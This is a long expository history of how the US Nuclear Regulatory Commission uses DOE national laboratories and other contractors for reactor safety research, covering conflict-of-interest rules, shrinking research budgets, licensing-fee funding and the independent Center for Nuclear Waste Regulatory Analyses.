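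SOARCA analyzed accidents at one reactor at a time, but three reactors at Fukushima melted down after the same tsunami. The NRC has since worked on a broader study of a single site that includes two reactors and their used fuel.

NRC staff use SAPHIRE to run a risk model of each operating plant for everyday decisions. Idaho National Laboratory supports the models. When a pump fails or a plant loses power, the staff can estimate how close the event came to damaging the core. In 1979, the NRC set up a program to study such near misses in response to the Lewis group's report.

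Plant owners have their own risk models, so the NRC can compare two estimates of the same event, though the two are not fully independent. According to the NRC, Idaho's analysis of operating experience supplies failure rates for both the agency's models and the owners'. Some of the underlying records come from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, under a long-term contract. If plants fail to report a type of breakdown, both models will underestimate how often it happens.

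## Conflicts of interest in the laboratories

The laboratories that wrote the NRC's codes and supply its failure rates also work for DOE, which owns them and promotes nuclear power, and for companies that the NRC regulates. A laboratory team that needs another NRC order to keep its staff has a reason to please the NRC too. These interests can bias results in different directions. DOE and a reactor company would both welcome a finding that a design is safe. The NRC's research managers might prefer a finding that supports a decision they have already made, or one that calls for another study.

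Pressure from the owner became a public quarrel in 1972, during the hearings on emergency core cooling.

### Laboratory witnesses at the cooling hearings

According to the federal appeals court's ruling in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (D.C. Cir. 1975), the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued its interim cooling criteria on 29 June 1971. On 30 November it opened a proceeding on whether to keep them. The hearings began in January 1972, and participants could question one another's witnesses, a right agencies rarely grant when writing rules. By April 1973 the hearings had taken 122 days and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript, according to the AEC's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973).

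The regulators presented thirteen witnesses to support their position. They also brought five from Oak Ridge and seven from the Aerojet Nuclear Company in Idaho. Some of these twelve disagreed with the regulators on technical points, at least at first. So did two members of the regulatory staff, who rejected much of the original position. The regulators also released their consultants' written comments, including those on subjects where the experts disagreed. Some laboratory scientists shared outside critics' doubts about the interim criteria but did not adopt their more alarming language.

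During the hearings, the regulators lowered the proposed temperature limit for the fuel tubes from 2,300°F to 2,200°F and added a limit on how much of the metal could oxidize, citing experiments on when the metal becomes brittle. Applicants would also have to calculate what happens when the tubes swell and burst. For pressurized water reactors, they could no longer estimate the flow in the hottest channel by multiplying the core's average flow by a fixed 0.8. Oak Ridge and Idaho had worked on such questions, but manufacturers and critics argued over the same evidence, so the changes cannot be attributed to the laboratory witnesses alone.

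The regulators gave this account while defending the fairness of their own hearing. A coalition of critics, the Consolidated National Intervenors, objected that the AEC had excluded discussion of the causes and likelihood of a pipe break. The regulators answered that the rule assumed a break had already happened, and that the coalition had used more than 50 of the 122 days for its questions. But the hearing board had no subpoena power, so outside groups could not compel laboratory employees to appear, and the laboratory staff who testified did so because the regulators chose to call them.

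The AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of 15 outside experts, answered written questions instead of testifying. It said that some parts of the cooling calculations had not yet been proved conservative, but that reactors of current design could still run without undue risk. A laboratory scientist could have held both views, so one who testified against the criteria did not necessarily want plants closed.

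That distinction mattered when the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and others asked the AEC to shut down twenty plants or reduce their power, citing witnesses who had criticized the interim criteria. The AEC refused, saying that none of the experts they cited supported doing so. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in May 1975. It reasoned that an agency could hardly hold a hearing on improving its standards if it had to close plants whenever a witness asked for stricter ones. The judges considered only whether the AEC had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, not whether its critics were right about the cooling systems.

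### Pressure from headquarters

Milton Shaw's reactor development division controlled the money for safety research, and Shaw thought it wasteful to study the course of an accident that good engineering would prevent. According to Idaho National Laboratory, he stopped work on the Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor when it was about 10 percent complete and ordered the project to meet much stricter quality standards. The original plan had been to break a coolant pipe in the winter of 1968 and let the core melt. Construction stopped from May 1968 to October 1970, and headquarters at times held back money that Congress had appropriated. Meanwhile, the regulators had to judge applications for much larger reactors without the test results.

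Shaw also had considerable power over the contractor's managers. Chuck Rice, the president of Aerojet Nuclear, recalled a dinner at which Shaw told the company's managers how badly they had done. Rice then stood up and praised them. The next day there was a meeting on whether to fire him. Rice explained that he needed the goodwill of the people who worked for him, and he kept his job.

Layoffs in Idaho continued into 1971, while Aerojet was hiring new people for the test reactor. Some employees suspected Shaw of using the reactor's money for breeder reactors, his main interest. Many came to believe that managers were getting rid of anyone who disagreed with the official view. In May 1972 Robert Gillette, a reporter for *Science*, published an article on the AEC whose title, as listed by Idaho National Laboratory, includes the words "the Way of the Dissenter is Hard". He wrote later that year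 that Idaho scientists had met him secretly at night on a back street and driven him to one of their homes.

Gillette's meeting is good evidence that the scientists were afraid, but weaker evidence that the AEC punished people for their technical opinions. The laboratory's history reports the belief about dissenters but names nobody who lost a job for dissenting, and the upheaval had other causes. The operating contract changed hands several times between 1966 and 1971. Shaw had taken the same hard line on quality after start-up failures at another Idaho reactor, where workers had installed sixteen control drives backwards. Rice told an Idaho congressman that formal procedures were replacing a system in which experts trusted one another to do their part.

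*No Undue Risk*, the NRC's history of reactor regulation, concludes that safety research had to compete for money with more popular development programs, and that regulators struggled to write well-supported criteria without that research. It does not settle press allegations that the AEC harassed employees or stopped research with unwelcome results.

Shaw's control of the budget could do harm without anyone changing a result. If an experiment was postponed, there was no result to check, whereas repeating an experiment may reveal a false measurement. Semiscale is evidence against this concern, because Shaw's division paid for those tests, they went badly for the industry, and the AEC tightened its criteria within about three months of the last one.

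Since the Atomic Energy Commission was split in 1975, nobody in Shaw's position has been able to withhold money from the regulators' projects in the same way, though DOE still chooses the laboratories' operators.

### What section 170A requires

In November 1978, Congress added section 170A to the Atomic Energy Act to address contractors' conflicts of interest. Before the NRC signs an agreement for research or technical advice, the other party must disclose any activities or relationships that might prevent it from giving impartial, technically sound help or give it an unfair competitive advantage. The NRC may sign if it finds little or no likelihood of a conflict, or if the terms of the agreement avoid one. If neither is possible, it may still sign if it finds that the agreement is in the best interests of the United States and adds terms that reduce the conflict.

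A conflict of interest typically arises when a laboratory advises both the NRC and a regulated company on the same technical subject. Suppose a laboratory helps a plant owner analyse cracks in a steam generator, and the NRC then wants help judging that owner's inspection program. The NRC could look for another supplier, exclude that plant from the work, or have its own staff check the laboratory's conclusions.

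If such steps do not avoid the conflict, NRC staff can request a waiver from the agency's top career official, the Executive Director for Operations. Travers (1999), in *Organizational Conflict of Interest Regarding Department of Energy Laboratories*, listed three conditions, all of which the NRC must meet:

- the work is vital to the NRC's program
- only a contractor with a possible conflict can do it satisfactorily
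- the NRC can neutralize the conflict through the contract or through technical review and surveillance

The NRC can ordinarily waive a conflict of interest only if it can neutralize the conflict. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 created an exception for DOE and the operators of its facilities. The NRC may use them despite a conflict if it determines that the conflict cannot be mitigated and that "adequate justification" exists. Private firms and universities have no such exception.

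There is a reasonable case for the exception. If only one laboratory has a shielded room for testing highly radioactive steel, refusing to use it leaves the NRC with the plant owner's data and nothing to compare them with. A measurement from a laboratory with a known conflict is usually better than none, because other experts can examine the method. The case is much weaker for technical advice, which the exception also covers, because the conclusion depends more on judgment and an outsider has less to examine.

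Section 170A also handles some conflicts better than others. A list of customers and consulting work can reveal a laboratory's ties to a reactor company, but it is little help in judging the general effect of belonging to a department that wants nuclear power to succeed, which is the same for every DOE laboratory and every order.

### The search for substitutes in 1998

In the late 1990s the NRC was running a pilot program, agreed in November 1997, to test whether it should regulate DOE's nuclear facilities. This gave it a particular reason to worry about DOE. If the NRC became their regulator, it would be asking DOE's laboratories for advice on rules that applied to DOE. The laboratories were also selling more of their services to companies.

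NRC staff therefore tried to find out who could replace the laboratories. They identified 28 technical areas in which the laboratories might have a conflict and advertised for alternatives in August and September 1998. Seventy-two firms and universities replied with 215 statements of what they could do. In February 1999, Travers reported to the commissioners in the paper SECY-99-043 that the staff had found at least one usable substitute in 24 of the 28 areas. The table lists ten of the 28 areas.

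| Technical area | Replies reviewed | Judged technically able | Of those, with a possible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire protection | 7 | 0 | |
| Radiation damage | 5 | 0 | |
| Digital instruments and controls | 2 | 0 | |
| Fuel behaviour | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mechanical engineering | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Steam generators | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Electrical engineering | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Severe-accident codes | 6 | 2 | 1 |
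| Human performance | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| Containment strength and ageing | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The staff found no viable substitute in the areas listed in the first four rows. None of the five firms that replied on radiation damage had facilities for testing irradiated materials. The fire protection firms had mostly done design work and non-research studies. The staff found a qualified company for fuel behaviour but ruled it out because it was doing similar work for plant owners. In an area that otherwise had substitutes, two firms could study how steel cracks in reactor water, but neither could test highly irradiated samples.

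In seven of the 24 areas with substitutes for the laboratories, every viable firm or university had a potential conflict. Fuel behaviour was an eighth area in which the NRC could have replaced the laboratories only with another contractor that had a possible conflict. This is the best argument for staying with the laboratories. Such conflicts arise because people learn how steam generators crack by working on them, and in the United States nearly all of that work is for plant owners, manufacturers or the government.

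The staff had assumed the worst case, in which the NRC would license DOE's facilities in all 28 areas. They also counted any potential conflict, and expected closer review to clear some firms. But they considered only firms that answered the advertisement, and many of these were small. A firm with fewer than 100 employees might have been able to do one project but not several at once. The offices that used the laboratories also helped judge the possible replacements, and an office that was content with its laboratory had little reason to rate them generously.

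Travers concluded that the existing procedures would work for most of the research, though the NRC might need far more waivers. For the rest, the NRC could look again for suppliers, issue a waiver for a whole class of work, or expand the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses, its own contracted research center, which accepted limits on outside work. As a last resort, it could ask Congress to change the law. Congress passed the exception for DOE six years later.

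The study was about DOE as a possible licence holder. The staff included the review of commercial licence applications among the kinds of laboratory work they considered free of potential conflict. That makes sense if a conflict means that the laboratory or its owner is a party to the case, but that definition leaves out the possibility that a department with a mission to expand nuclear power might prefer the application to succeed.

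### What a conflict file can show

In a 2010 audit of the NRC's laboratory agreements, the NRC Office of the Inspector General faulted many of the reasons for choosing a laboratory but found that 35 of the 37 files in its random sample had addressed conflicts of interest. One of the other two files contained the NRC's standard request for disclosure but no answer from the laboratory. The other lacked the laboratory's proposal, which should have contained the answer.

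Six files showed a potential conflict. The auditors found that the project manager had taken the proper steps in all six, which in three cases included getting a waiver. If the sample was typical, about 30 of the 186 agreements then active had a potential conflict and about 15 had a waiver. With so few files, the true numbers could be half or nearly twice as large, but either way waivers were a regular part of the system by 2009.

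The auditors checked whether the NRC followed its procedures, and their evidence on that point is fairly strong. A complete file shows that the laboratory answered the question about conflicts of interest and that someone at the NRC considered the answer. If the NRC later discovers that the laboratory hid a customer, the file also shows that the laboratory had been asked.

Disclosing every customer does not prevent a laboratory from favouring one, and a laboratory with a serious potential conflict can still produce excellent work. A waiver records a decision to accept a conflict and is no evidence that the conflict was harmless. The sample also left out work that the NRC had moved elsewhere. In one earlier case, the NRC gave a review of spent fuel to its waste research center because the laboratory it had first considered had a significant conflict. The rules worked in that case, but it would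 not appear in a sample of laboratory agreements.

Auditors would have to study the results to look for bias itself. They could compare a laboratory's estimates with those of a team that has different customers, or compare drafts with final reports to see whether awkward findings had become milder. They could also list the experiments that researchers proposed and managers rejected, which would be the only way to catch the kind of influence Shaw had.

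The NRC's 1990 study of severe accidents used earthquake estimates for the Surry plant from both Lawrence Livermore, a DOE laboratory, and the power companies' research institute, though not as a test of bias. Livermore's estimates led to a much higher frequency of core damage. A laboratory trying to please its owner or the industry would be unlikely to produce the higher estimates. But the comparison covers only earthquakes at one plant, and the two teams used different methods.

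### The pull of the next order

Section 170A does not treat a laboratory's work for the NRC as a conflict of interest, because the section is meant to protect the NRC's interests as the client. Yet a research team can depend heavily on a regulator that supplies only a small part of its laboratory's income. According to a chart published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the NRC provided $8.3 million for light-water reactor safety projects there in fiscal year 1977. The laboratory could have survived without that money, but the people on those projects might have had to find other work.

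It is hard to predict how wanting more work from the NRC would affect a laboratory's findings. A team that wants a follow-on order gains from reporting that important questions remain open, which would make the safety of nuclear power look less certain than it is. The team may also hesitate to tell the NRC that an existing rule rests on a mistake. Yet Idaho researchers found a mistake in the NRC's fuel limit for power surges and reported it while the NRC was paying for their tests. They were evidently free to report it, but they had no power to make the NRC correct the limit promptly.

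Competition would make the NRC less dependent on a given team but might make that team more eager to please, since a rival could take the next order. Under long agreements, researchers can disagree with a project manager without immediately risking their jobs, but both sides can easily stop asking whether someone else would do better.

### DOE as a reactor authority in 2025 and 2026

In 1999 the NRC was preparing for the possibility that it would regulate DOE. In 2025 the federal government instead gave DOE a larger part in approving commercial designs. President Donald Trump signed several executive orders on nuclear power that May. One directed DOE to set up a program for test reactors outside the national laboratories, with the goal of starting a chain reaction in at least three by 4 July 2026. Another directed the NRC to create a faster route for designs that DOE or the Pentagon had already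 tested and found to work safely. The NRC was to concentrate on risks from the new commercial use and not reexamine those the departments had already addressed.

On 8 January 2026, the NRC released guidance on its staff's role in reactor reviews by the Departments of Energy and Defense (Camacho, 2026, *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews*). The guidance lets NRC staff observe the departments' work, ask questions and submit comments.

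Supporters of the larger role for DOE and the Pentagon point out that both have regulated their own reactors for decades. A reactor that has run also provides measurements that calculations cannot replace. NRC staff who watch the review can raise a problem while it is still cheap to fix. Brooke Poole Clark, a former NRC general counsel now at the law firm Morgan Lewis, told Camacho that the guidance does not replace the NRC's licensing process and makes cooperation between the agencies more visible.

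Opponents worry that the NRC will be unable to double-check the departments' conclusions. NRC staff can influence a review by asking questions and commenting, but they have no veto. Taking part could also make them less independent later, because someone who saw an analysis in a DOE review and raised no objection may be reluctant to find fault with it when the company applies for a commercial licence. How serious both concerns are depends on whether the NRC can still reopen a question and pay for its own analysis when it has doubts.

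A laboratory could be involved at every stage of a reactor's development and licensing. Idaho National Laboratory hosts DOE's National Reactor Innovation Center, which helps companies build and test new reactors, and it also supports the NRC's risk models. A company might test its fuel at a laboratory, and DOE might then ask the laboratory's engineers to help review the company's safety analysis. If the company applied for a commercial licence two years later, the NRC might want the same laboratory to check the fuel calculations. Raising a serious doubt then would suggest that the laboratory had missed a problem during both the testing and the DOE review.

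One practical reason to use the same laboratory is that its engineers would know the fuel better than anyone outside the company, and a new team might need a year to catch up. The NRC could ask for people who had not worked on the earlier stages and have its own staff repeat the most important calculations. Using a different DOE laboratory would avoid asking colleagues to criticize one another, but DOE would own that laboratory too and would already have approved the test reactor. DOE would then have an interest in the success of a particular design, which is a more direct conflict than a general wish to promote nuclear power.

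Under section 170A, the laboratory would have to disclose its earlier work for the company and for DOE. If the conflict could not be mitigated, the NRC could use the 2005 exception. But the conflict check happens only when the NRC places an order. If the NRC accepts DOE's conclusion about the fuel and orders no work of its own, nobody has to disclose anything to the NRC or justify a waiver. The main protection against a biased analysis is then whatever NRC staff noticed when they sat in on DOE's review.

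## Budgets, ageing facilities and the regulator's own expertise

What NRC staff notice in a DOE review or a contractor's report depends on what they already know. An agency that buys research needs people who can tell which uncertainties would change a decision and what a test facility can measure, both to choose the research question and to interpret the results. A manager who did not know that Semiscale's small vessel exaggerated the effect of hot walls could have mistaken its test results for a prediction of how a power plant would behave. A wrong number is even harder to spot, because nobody has asked about it. For example, it was Idaho researchers who found the mistake in the NRC's own fuel limit for power surges.

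*Revitalizing Nuclear Safety Research* (1986) is the fullest outside study of whether the NRC had such people. The NRC sponsored it, and it was written by a committee of the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academies. On reactor cooling, the committee wrote that the NRC must do enough research to know "whether industry has done the right work, correctly and competently", and what the results mean. It would have let the NRC use consultants or laboratory staff to interpret industry's data. Laboratory staff can catch manufacturers' mistakes this way, but the NRC still needs its own experts to check the laboratories' work.

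### Research spending since 1975

The table shows how much money the research office had for outside contracts. The first three figures come from an appendix to the 1986 study, the National Academies' *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development*, and the last from the NRC's research plan for 2021 to 2023. The right-hand column adjusts for US consumer price inflation.

| Fiscal year | Research contracts ($ million) | In 2021 dollars ($ million) |
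|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 52 | 260 |
| 1981 | 209 | 620 |
| 1986 (planned) | 108 | 270 |
| 2021 | 41.5 | 41.5 |

After inflation, contract money fell by about 93 percent between 1981 and 2021. The 2021 figure is slightly overstated because it includes travel and $10.6 million carried over from earlier budgets. In 1981 the Idaho laboratory received 39 percent of the total, mostly because of the Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor. After inflation, that share was nearly six times the research office's whole contract budget in 2021. These figures exclude research that other NRC offices bought, which the 1986 committee estimated at $10 million or more a year.

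Staff numbers fell much less than spending on outside research. The research director had more than 200 professionals in 1986 and 197 positions of all kinds in 2021, which cost $39.3 million. In 1986 the office had up to $1.3 million of outside research for each professional, in 2021 dollars. By 2021 it had about $210,000 for each position and was spending almost as much on its own people as on contractors. That mix suits an office that checks calculations, since its staff can repeat them, but it gives them few chances to learn how an experiment goes wrong.

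### Why the money shrank

Part of the decline came from the normal end of a large project. Spending had quadrupled between 1975 and 1981, first for the Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor and then in response to Three Mile Island. The accident shifted attention from large pipe breaks to small leaks and melting cores, and the NRC ended the Idaho program. Research on risk doubled between 1981 and 1986, and Sandia's contracts stayed at about $24 million a year while total spending halved.

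The NRC also cancelled all its research on advanced reactors, less because questions had been settled than because the need seemed remote. US companies had ordered no nuclear plant for almost a decade. The 1986 committee objected that DOE and the manufacturers were paying to develop new designs without knowing what safety standard the NRC would apply. In 2021 the research office still had only ten positions and $4 million of contracts for advanced reactors, and it was using DOE's computer codes to prepare for licence applications.

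The National Academies study's chapter on management, *Eliminating Barriers to an Effective Program of Nuclear Safety Research*, also blames politics. The White House budget office kept cutting the NRC's budget without considering the effect on safety research. In Congress, some members wanted research to produce tighter rules and others wanted it to justify looser ones, and neither group had much interest in a stable program. The decline continued after the 1980s. Chairman Richard Meserve opened a May 2001 briefing by noting that research funds had been falling for more than a decade, even before adjusting for inflation, according to the NRC's *Official Transcript of Proceedings*.

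### Research paid for by licence holders

In 1990 Congress required the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. It later lowered the share to 90 percent. Since fiscal year 2021 the NRC has again had to recover nearly all of its budget, apart from excluded costs such as preparing rules for advanced reactors. Applicants pay service fees for work on their own applications, and licence holders also pay annual fees. Research that serves no particular applicant must be funded from the annual fees or the excluded money. In a September 2026 letter released by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), senators used the same division when they asked the NRC who was paying for its current rewriting of the rules.

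Critics of this system can argue that it gives plant owners a reason to limit research. An owner pays for research that might lead to stricter rules for its own plant, and each owner's bill grows when other plants close. Owners can complain about their bills to Congress, which sets the NRC's budget. People who live near a plant have as much interest in the research, but they aren't billed for it and so lack the owners' grounds for complaint.

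The opposite reading is that fees work like a tax, because Congress decides the total, the NRC chooses the projects, and an owner who dislikes an experiment cannot withhold payment. Fees also reduce the burden on the federal budget, which should make research easier to defend when Congress wants to cut the deficit. The 1986 committee likewise treated control of the money as separate from its source.

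The budget history does not show whether charging fees to licence holders reduced research spending. Spending fell fastest between 1981 and 1986, before the NRC had to recover most of its costs, so fees cannot explain that drop. It kept falling in the 1990s, when licence holders were paying nearly all of the NRC's costs, but nobody was ordering reactors then, which could also explain the decline.

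In March 2026 the NRC proposed fixed caps on the service fees for some reviews, a change that could reduce the money available for research. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) warned that the caps could make it harder for the agency to recover its costs, though the agency may have ways to cope. If a review costs more than its cap, the NRC has to find the difference elsewhere, and it can postpone an experiment more easily than a licence review with a legal deadline.

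### What the 1986 committee found inside the NRC

The committee did not say how much the NRC should spend. Some senior NRC staff had told it that funding was "grossly inadequate", while others thought the program could still be cut slightly. The committee thought that bad management was a larger problem than funding, and that more money would not fix it.

Fewer and fewer of the senior research staff had done research. In 1980 the commissioners had decided to merge the research office with the office that wrote standards, hoping to turn results into rules more smoothly, and put the standards director in charge. Over the next few years former standards staff took over as research managers, and the committee believed that formal procedure had displaced technical judgment. It suggested separating the two functions again and hiring experienced researchers, even if they would stay only two years.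 The chapter gives no count of managers with research experience, so this finding rests on what people told the committee.

The office that licensed reactors took little interest in the results. Researchers sent it letters summarizing their findings, but its staff apparently did not read them or could not use them. The committee wanted branch staff from the two offices to meet for an hour or two every week. Seven years after Three Mile Island, the committee also found almost no research on human factors, the study of how people operate and maintain a plant. Laboratories had little expertise in the subject, so an agency that routinely hired laboratories was less likely to notice the gap.

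National laboratories did more than 80 percent of the work, and the committee saw no valid basis for giving them nearly all of it. The laboratories did good work and had unusual equipment, but the committee thought the NRC also used them because it could easily transfer money to them and avoid the appearance of a conflict with industry. The NRC had sometimes told university researchers to get a subcontract from a laboratory, which the committee considered legally dubious. The committee recommended fair competition for contracts and more grants for universities, which received less than 3 percent of the money. The NRC's inspector general was still making a similar complaint in 2010.

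### Sharing costs with industry and other countries

As budgets fell, the NRC had more reason to let others pay for research. The committee thought industry should fund much of the research the NRC needed, and that the NRC should more often use its power to order such work. The agency had already ordered research on the reliability of relief valves this way. To protect its independence, it would need access to the facilities and raw data, outside review of the results, and people able to interpret them. The NRC should pay for the research itself if it needed an answer sooner than industry would provide one, if nobody yet knew enough to specify the work, or if its independence was at stake. Its independence was at stake in emergency planning, for example, because owners and the NRC disagreed about how much planning a plant needed.

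Joint projects had a mixed record. Companies told the NRC as little as they could, for fear of prompting a long regulatory response, and NRC staff suspected them of stalling. As a compromise for severe accident research, the committee proposed that the two sides run experiments together but develop their methods of analysis separately. Both would then trust the measurements, and the NRC could still disagree about what they meant for a plant.

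The NRC first signed a research agreement with its main industry partner, the Electric Power Research Institute, in 1997. Weiss (2021), in *NRC, EPRI Renew Co-Op Research Agreement*, reported a renewal to 30 September 2026 that covered subjects including ageing parts, plant modernization and risk analysis. The agreement does not commit either partner to provide money or staff, and they arrange funding project by project. Either partner can therefore leave a project it no longer trusts.

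Sharing the cost of an experiment has not stopped the NRC from acting on the result. It funded the hydrogen burns in Nevada jointly with the institute, and it tightened its hydrogen rules in 1985. The greater danger is that joint funding will influence which experiments are run. An industry partner has little reason to help pay for a test that could only lead to a stricter limit, and an agency with a small budget may never run that test alone. By 2021, three of the four projects in the NRC branch that studies fires and floods were either ending or joint efforts. One joint project was on violent electrical faults that can damage nearby equipment.

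Foreign regulators are easier partners in this respect, since they gain nothing from the approval of a US application. According to the NRC, its research office was managing more than 100 agreements with 35 countries in January 2026. But partners have their own reactors and priorities. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Biennial Review and Evaluation of NRC Safety Research Program* (2021) praised the joint work but urged the staff to make sure it met the NRC's own needs.

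### The loss of the Halden reactor

In 1986 the United States was planning to close all its large test facilities for existing types of reactor. Japan, France and Italy were building or planning new ones to study small leaks, and the National Research Council committee advised the NRC to take part in them for the long term. The committee also mentioned a shared program at the Halden research reactor in Norway. A regulator pays far less to use a foreign facility than to run its own, but the foreign owner can close it.

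Norway's Institute for Energy Technology closed its Halden research reactor in 2018. A group of countries had shared the cost of experiments there since 1958. Researchers could put instruments inside fuel rods and follow the temperature and pressure for years while the reactor ran. Laboratories can still examine used fuel without Halden, but they cannot easily reconstruct how the fuel behaved while it was in the reactor.

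Replacing even part of Halden's work took several years and many partners. The FIDES group of joint fuel experiments began in 2021, three years after Halden closed. Its Idaho reactor, TREAT, exposes fuel to short bursts of power, so it cannot do Halden's long tests. In December 2021 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote that foreign partners were supplying some of the data Halden used to provide. But it remained concerned, especially about advanced reactors and new fuels designed to withstand accidents better, for which few measurements existed. It advised the NRC's research office to tell designers what data the agency would need. That advice is sensible, but it relies more on the companies seeking licences to supply the evidence.

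### Reviews by the advisory committee

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has reviewed NRC research on and off for decades. Congress once required a report every year. The 1986 study found that these reports had no apparent effect and that Congress no longer seemed to use them. The committee had asked to stop writing them. It had warned repeatedly that falling budgets were endangering the program, but could not say how much money would be enough.

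In September 1997 the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to examine the need for the agency's safety research, its scope and its balance. The committee responded with *Review and Evaluation of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Safety Research Program* (1998). Its later advice sometimes changed which research the NRC bought. The committee recommended ending four projects, and the research office agreed to two of the cuts and changed its 2002 budget, according to the NRC. The two projects were a set of guidelines for reviewing control rooms and an international program on how the bottom of a reactor vessel fails.

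The 2021 review was favourable. The committee judged that the research met the agency's current needs and that the office was preparing better for new technology. It also reported that staff shortages had delayed some projects, including the NRC's whole-site risk study. It wanted research requests to include an end date so that old projects would not continue unnecessarily. Much of its information came from briefings by the research office, whose staff had an interest in presenting the program well. The committee was confident enough to recommend reporting every three years instead of every two.

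The next report, in March 2025, covered 11 projects. Tappert (2025) replied for the research office in *Triennial Review and Evaluation of NRC Safety Research Program* that it would consider the advice, which included improving guidance on radioactive releases from advanced reactors. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to cut the advisory committee's work to the legal minimum. The NRC describes that minimum as reviewing new reactors and proposed safety standards, which does not include research. The committee now takes on other work only if the commissioners ask for it, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Safety Panel Trims Agenda After New Order*, a summary of an NRC notice. Another research review would therefore require the commissioners to request an evaluation of their own program.

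### The research office in 2026

The same order led the NRC to reorganize in 2026. Section 205 of the Energy Reorganization Act created the research office, so only Congress can abolish it. The NRC kept the office but classed it as a support office, outside the divisions for new reactors, operating reactors and nuclear materials, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction* (2026). The office also took over the agency's technical training (NRC, *Changes Ahead*), so it may gain staff without gaining researchers.

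GAO's *Nuclear Power* (September 2026) found that the NRC as a whole had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. A July 2024 law had given the agency three new ways to attract and keep staff: direct hiring, more flexible pay and bonuses. Two years later, the NRC had paid $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people but had not used direct hiring or the more flexible pay. NRC officials said they first needed to finish the reorganization and assess their workforce, but they had repeatedly delayed the planning tool for that assessment.

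GAO's count covers every office, so it does not show how many researchers left. The research office's list of managers gives some idea of the turnover there. In January 2026, the division responsible for the NRC's computer codes for coolant flow and core melting had an acting director, an acting deputy and three acting branch chiefs. An acting manager may know the subject well but is less able to plan a five-year experiment.

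Morgan Lewis reported that the NRC has also said it will "right-size" its research and make more use of work that DOE does through the national laboratories. That could save money and avoid repeating tests. But when the NRC uses a study that DOE ordered, DOE has already chosen the question, and NRC staff have to work out for themselves what it left out.

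## Regulators with a dedicated research body

If DOE chooses the research question and also owns the laboratory, the NRC has few ways to check the answer. One alternative is a research body that works mainly for the regulator. Since 1987 the NRC has sponsored one, the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses in San Antonio, Texas. France, Germany and Japan set up larger bodies that also covered reactors.

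### A repository with DOE as the applicant

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made DOE responsible for burying the country's used reactor fuel and other highly radioactive waste, and the NRC responsible for licensing the site. In 1987 Congress limited the search to Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Several DOE laboratories were already studying the mountain for the department. If the NRC had hired them to check DOE's application, the same laboratories would have worked for both the applicant and the regulator.

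NRC staff gave two reasons for a separate center in a 1985 paper, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's audit *Oversight of the Federally Funded Research and Development Center Contract* (2023). The NRC's contractors had to be free of conflicts of interest with any party to the licensing hearings, and the agency needed the same experts throughout a process it expected to last 20 years or more. In October 1987, the NRC hired the Southwest Research Institute (SwRI), a nonprofit engineering organization, to run the center as the agency's only federally funded research and development center.

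The center's main task under its charter is to support the NRC's high-level waste program. SwRI also agreed to limits on outside work, which allowed Travers to tell the commissioners in 1999 that the center had a "very low potential" for conflicts of interest. The national laboratories had a higher potential for conflicts. When NRC staff planned a later project on spent fuel at Sandia, for example, the NRC had to consider a possible conflict because Sandia was about to take on a new role in DOE's waste program.

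The commissioners soon wanted to use the center for more than waste. *Staff Review of the Use and Need for Continued Sponsorship* (Chilk, 1991) records their unanimous decision to extend the contract for five years. They also told the staff to look for other NRC programs that could use the center's skills and to study whether the Environmental Protection Agency should be allowed to use the center.

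The center's narrow charter and the limits on its outside work kept it independent but also prevented it from becoming a general substitute for the laboratories. In 1999 the center was already helping the NRC with quality assurance and with plans to regulate some DOE facilities, and Travers listed expanding the center as one way to replace laboratories with conflicts of interest. But work outside the charter needed a legal exception meant for preserving capabilities the country might need in an emergency, and Travers warned that the NRC might not be able to keep using that exception.

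### What the center found

The center (CNWRA) had its own laboratories, though nothing on the scale of a test reactor. A leaflet on the CNWRA describes geologists deforming layers of sand to see how faults and basins form. Engineers built small tunnels in model rock and shook them repeatedly to simulate earthquakes. To estimate how waste might spread from a repository, other researchers studied the Nopal uranium deposit in Mexico, where radioactive material has been moving naturally through rock for a very long time.

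One dispute with DOE was about how likely magma was to break into the repository. The NRC's rules let DOE ignore any event with less than 1 chance in 10,000 of happening in 10,000 years, or about 1 in 100 million per year. DOE's panel of outside experts put the average probability at about 1.5 in 100 million per year. Researchers at the center, who gave more weight to the way faults guide rising magma, estimated between 1 and 10 in 100 million. DOE had to analyse an eruption either way. But the expected radiation dose from eruptions rises in proportion to their probability, so that part of the risk was nearly seven times as large under the center's highest estimate as under DOE's average.

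The center also tested the nickel alloy that DOE had chosen for the outside of its waste containers. The alloy resists corrosion well, but the researchers found that hot, salty water could attack it in narrow crevices if the water contained too little nitrate. The containers' resistance to corrosion therefore depended on the chemistry of the water dripping onto them as well as on the alloy.

The NRC and the center combined such results in their own computer model of the whole repository. The model used different equations from DOE's, which gave the NRC an independent check that it often lacks when an applicant's reactor code was developed from a laboratory code. Much of the data about the mountain still came from DOE, which had dug the tunnels and drilled the boreholes.

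The center's work influenced the application long before DOE filed it. In 2000 and 2001, NRC staff and the center's researchers went through the open technical questions with DOE, and DOE made 293 agreements to supply more information. That number indicates how closely the NRC and the center examined DOE's work, but not how many of the questions mattered to the repository's safety.

### When the repository stalled

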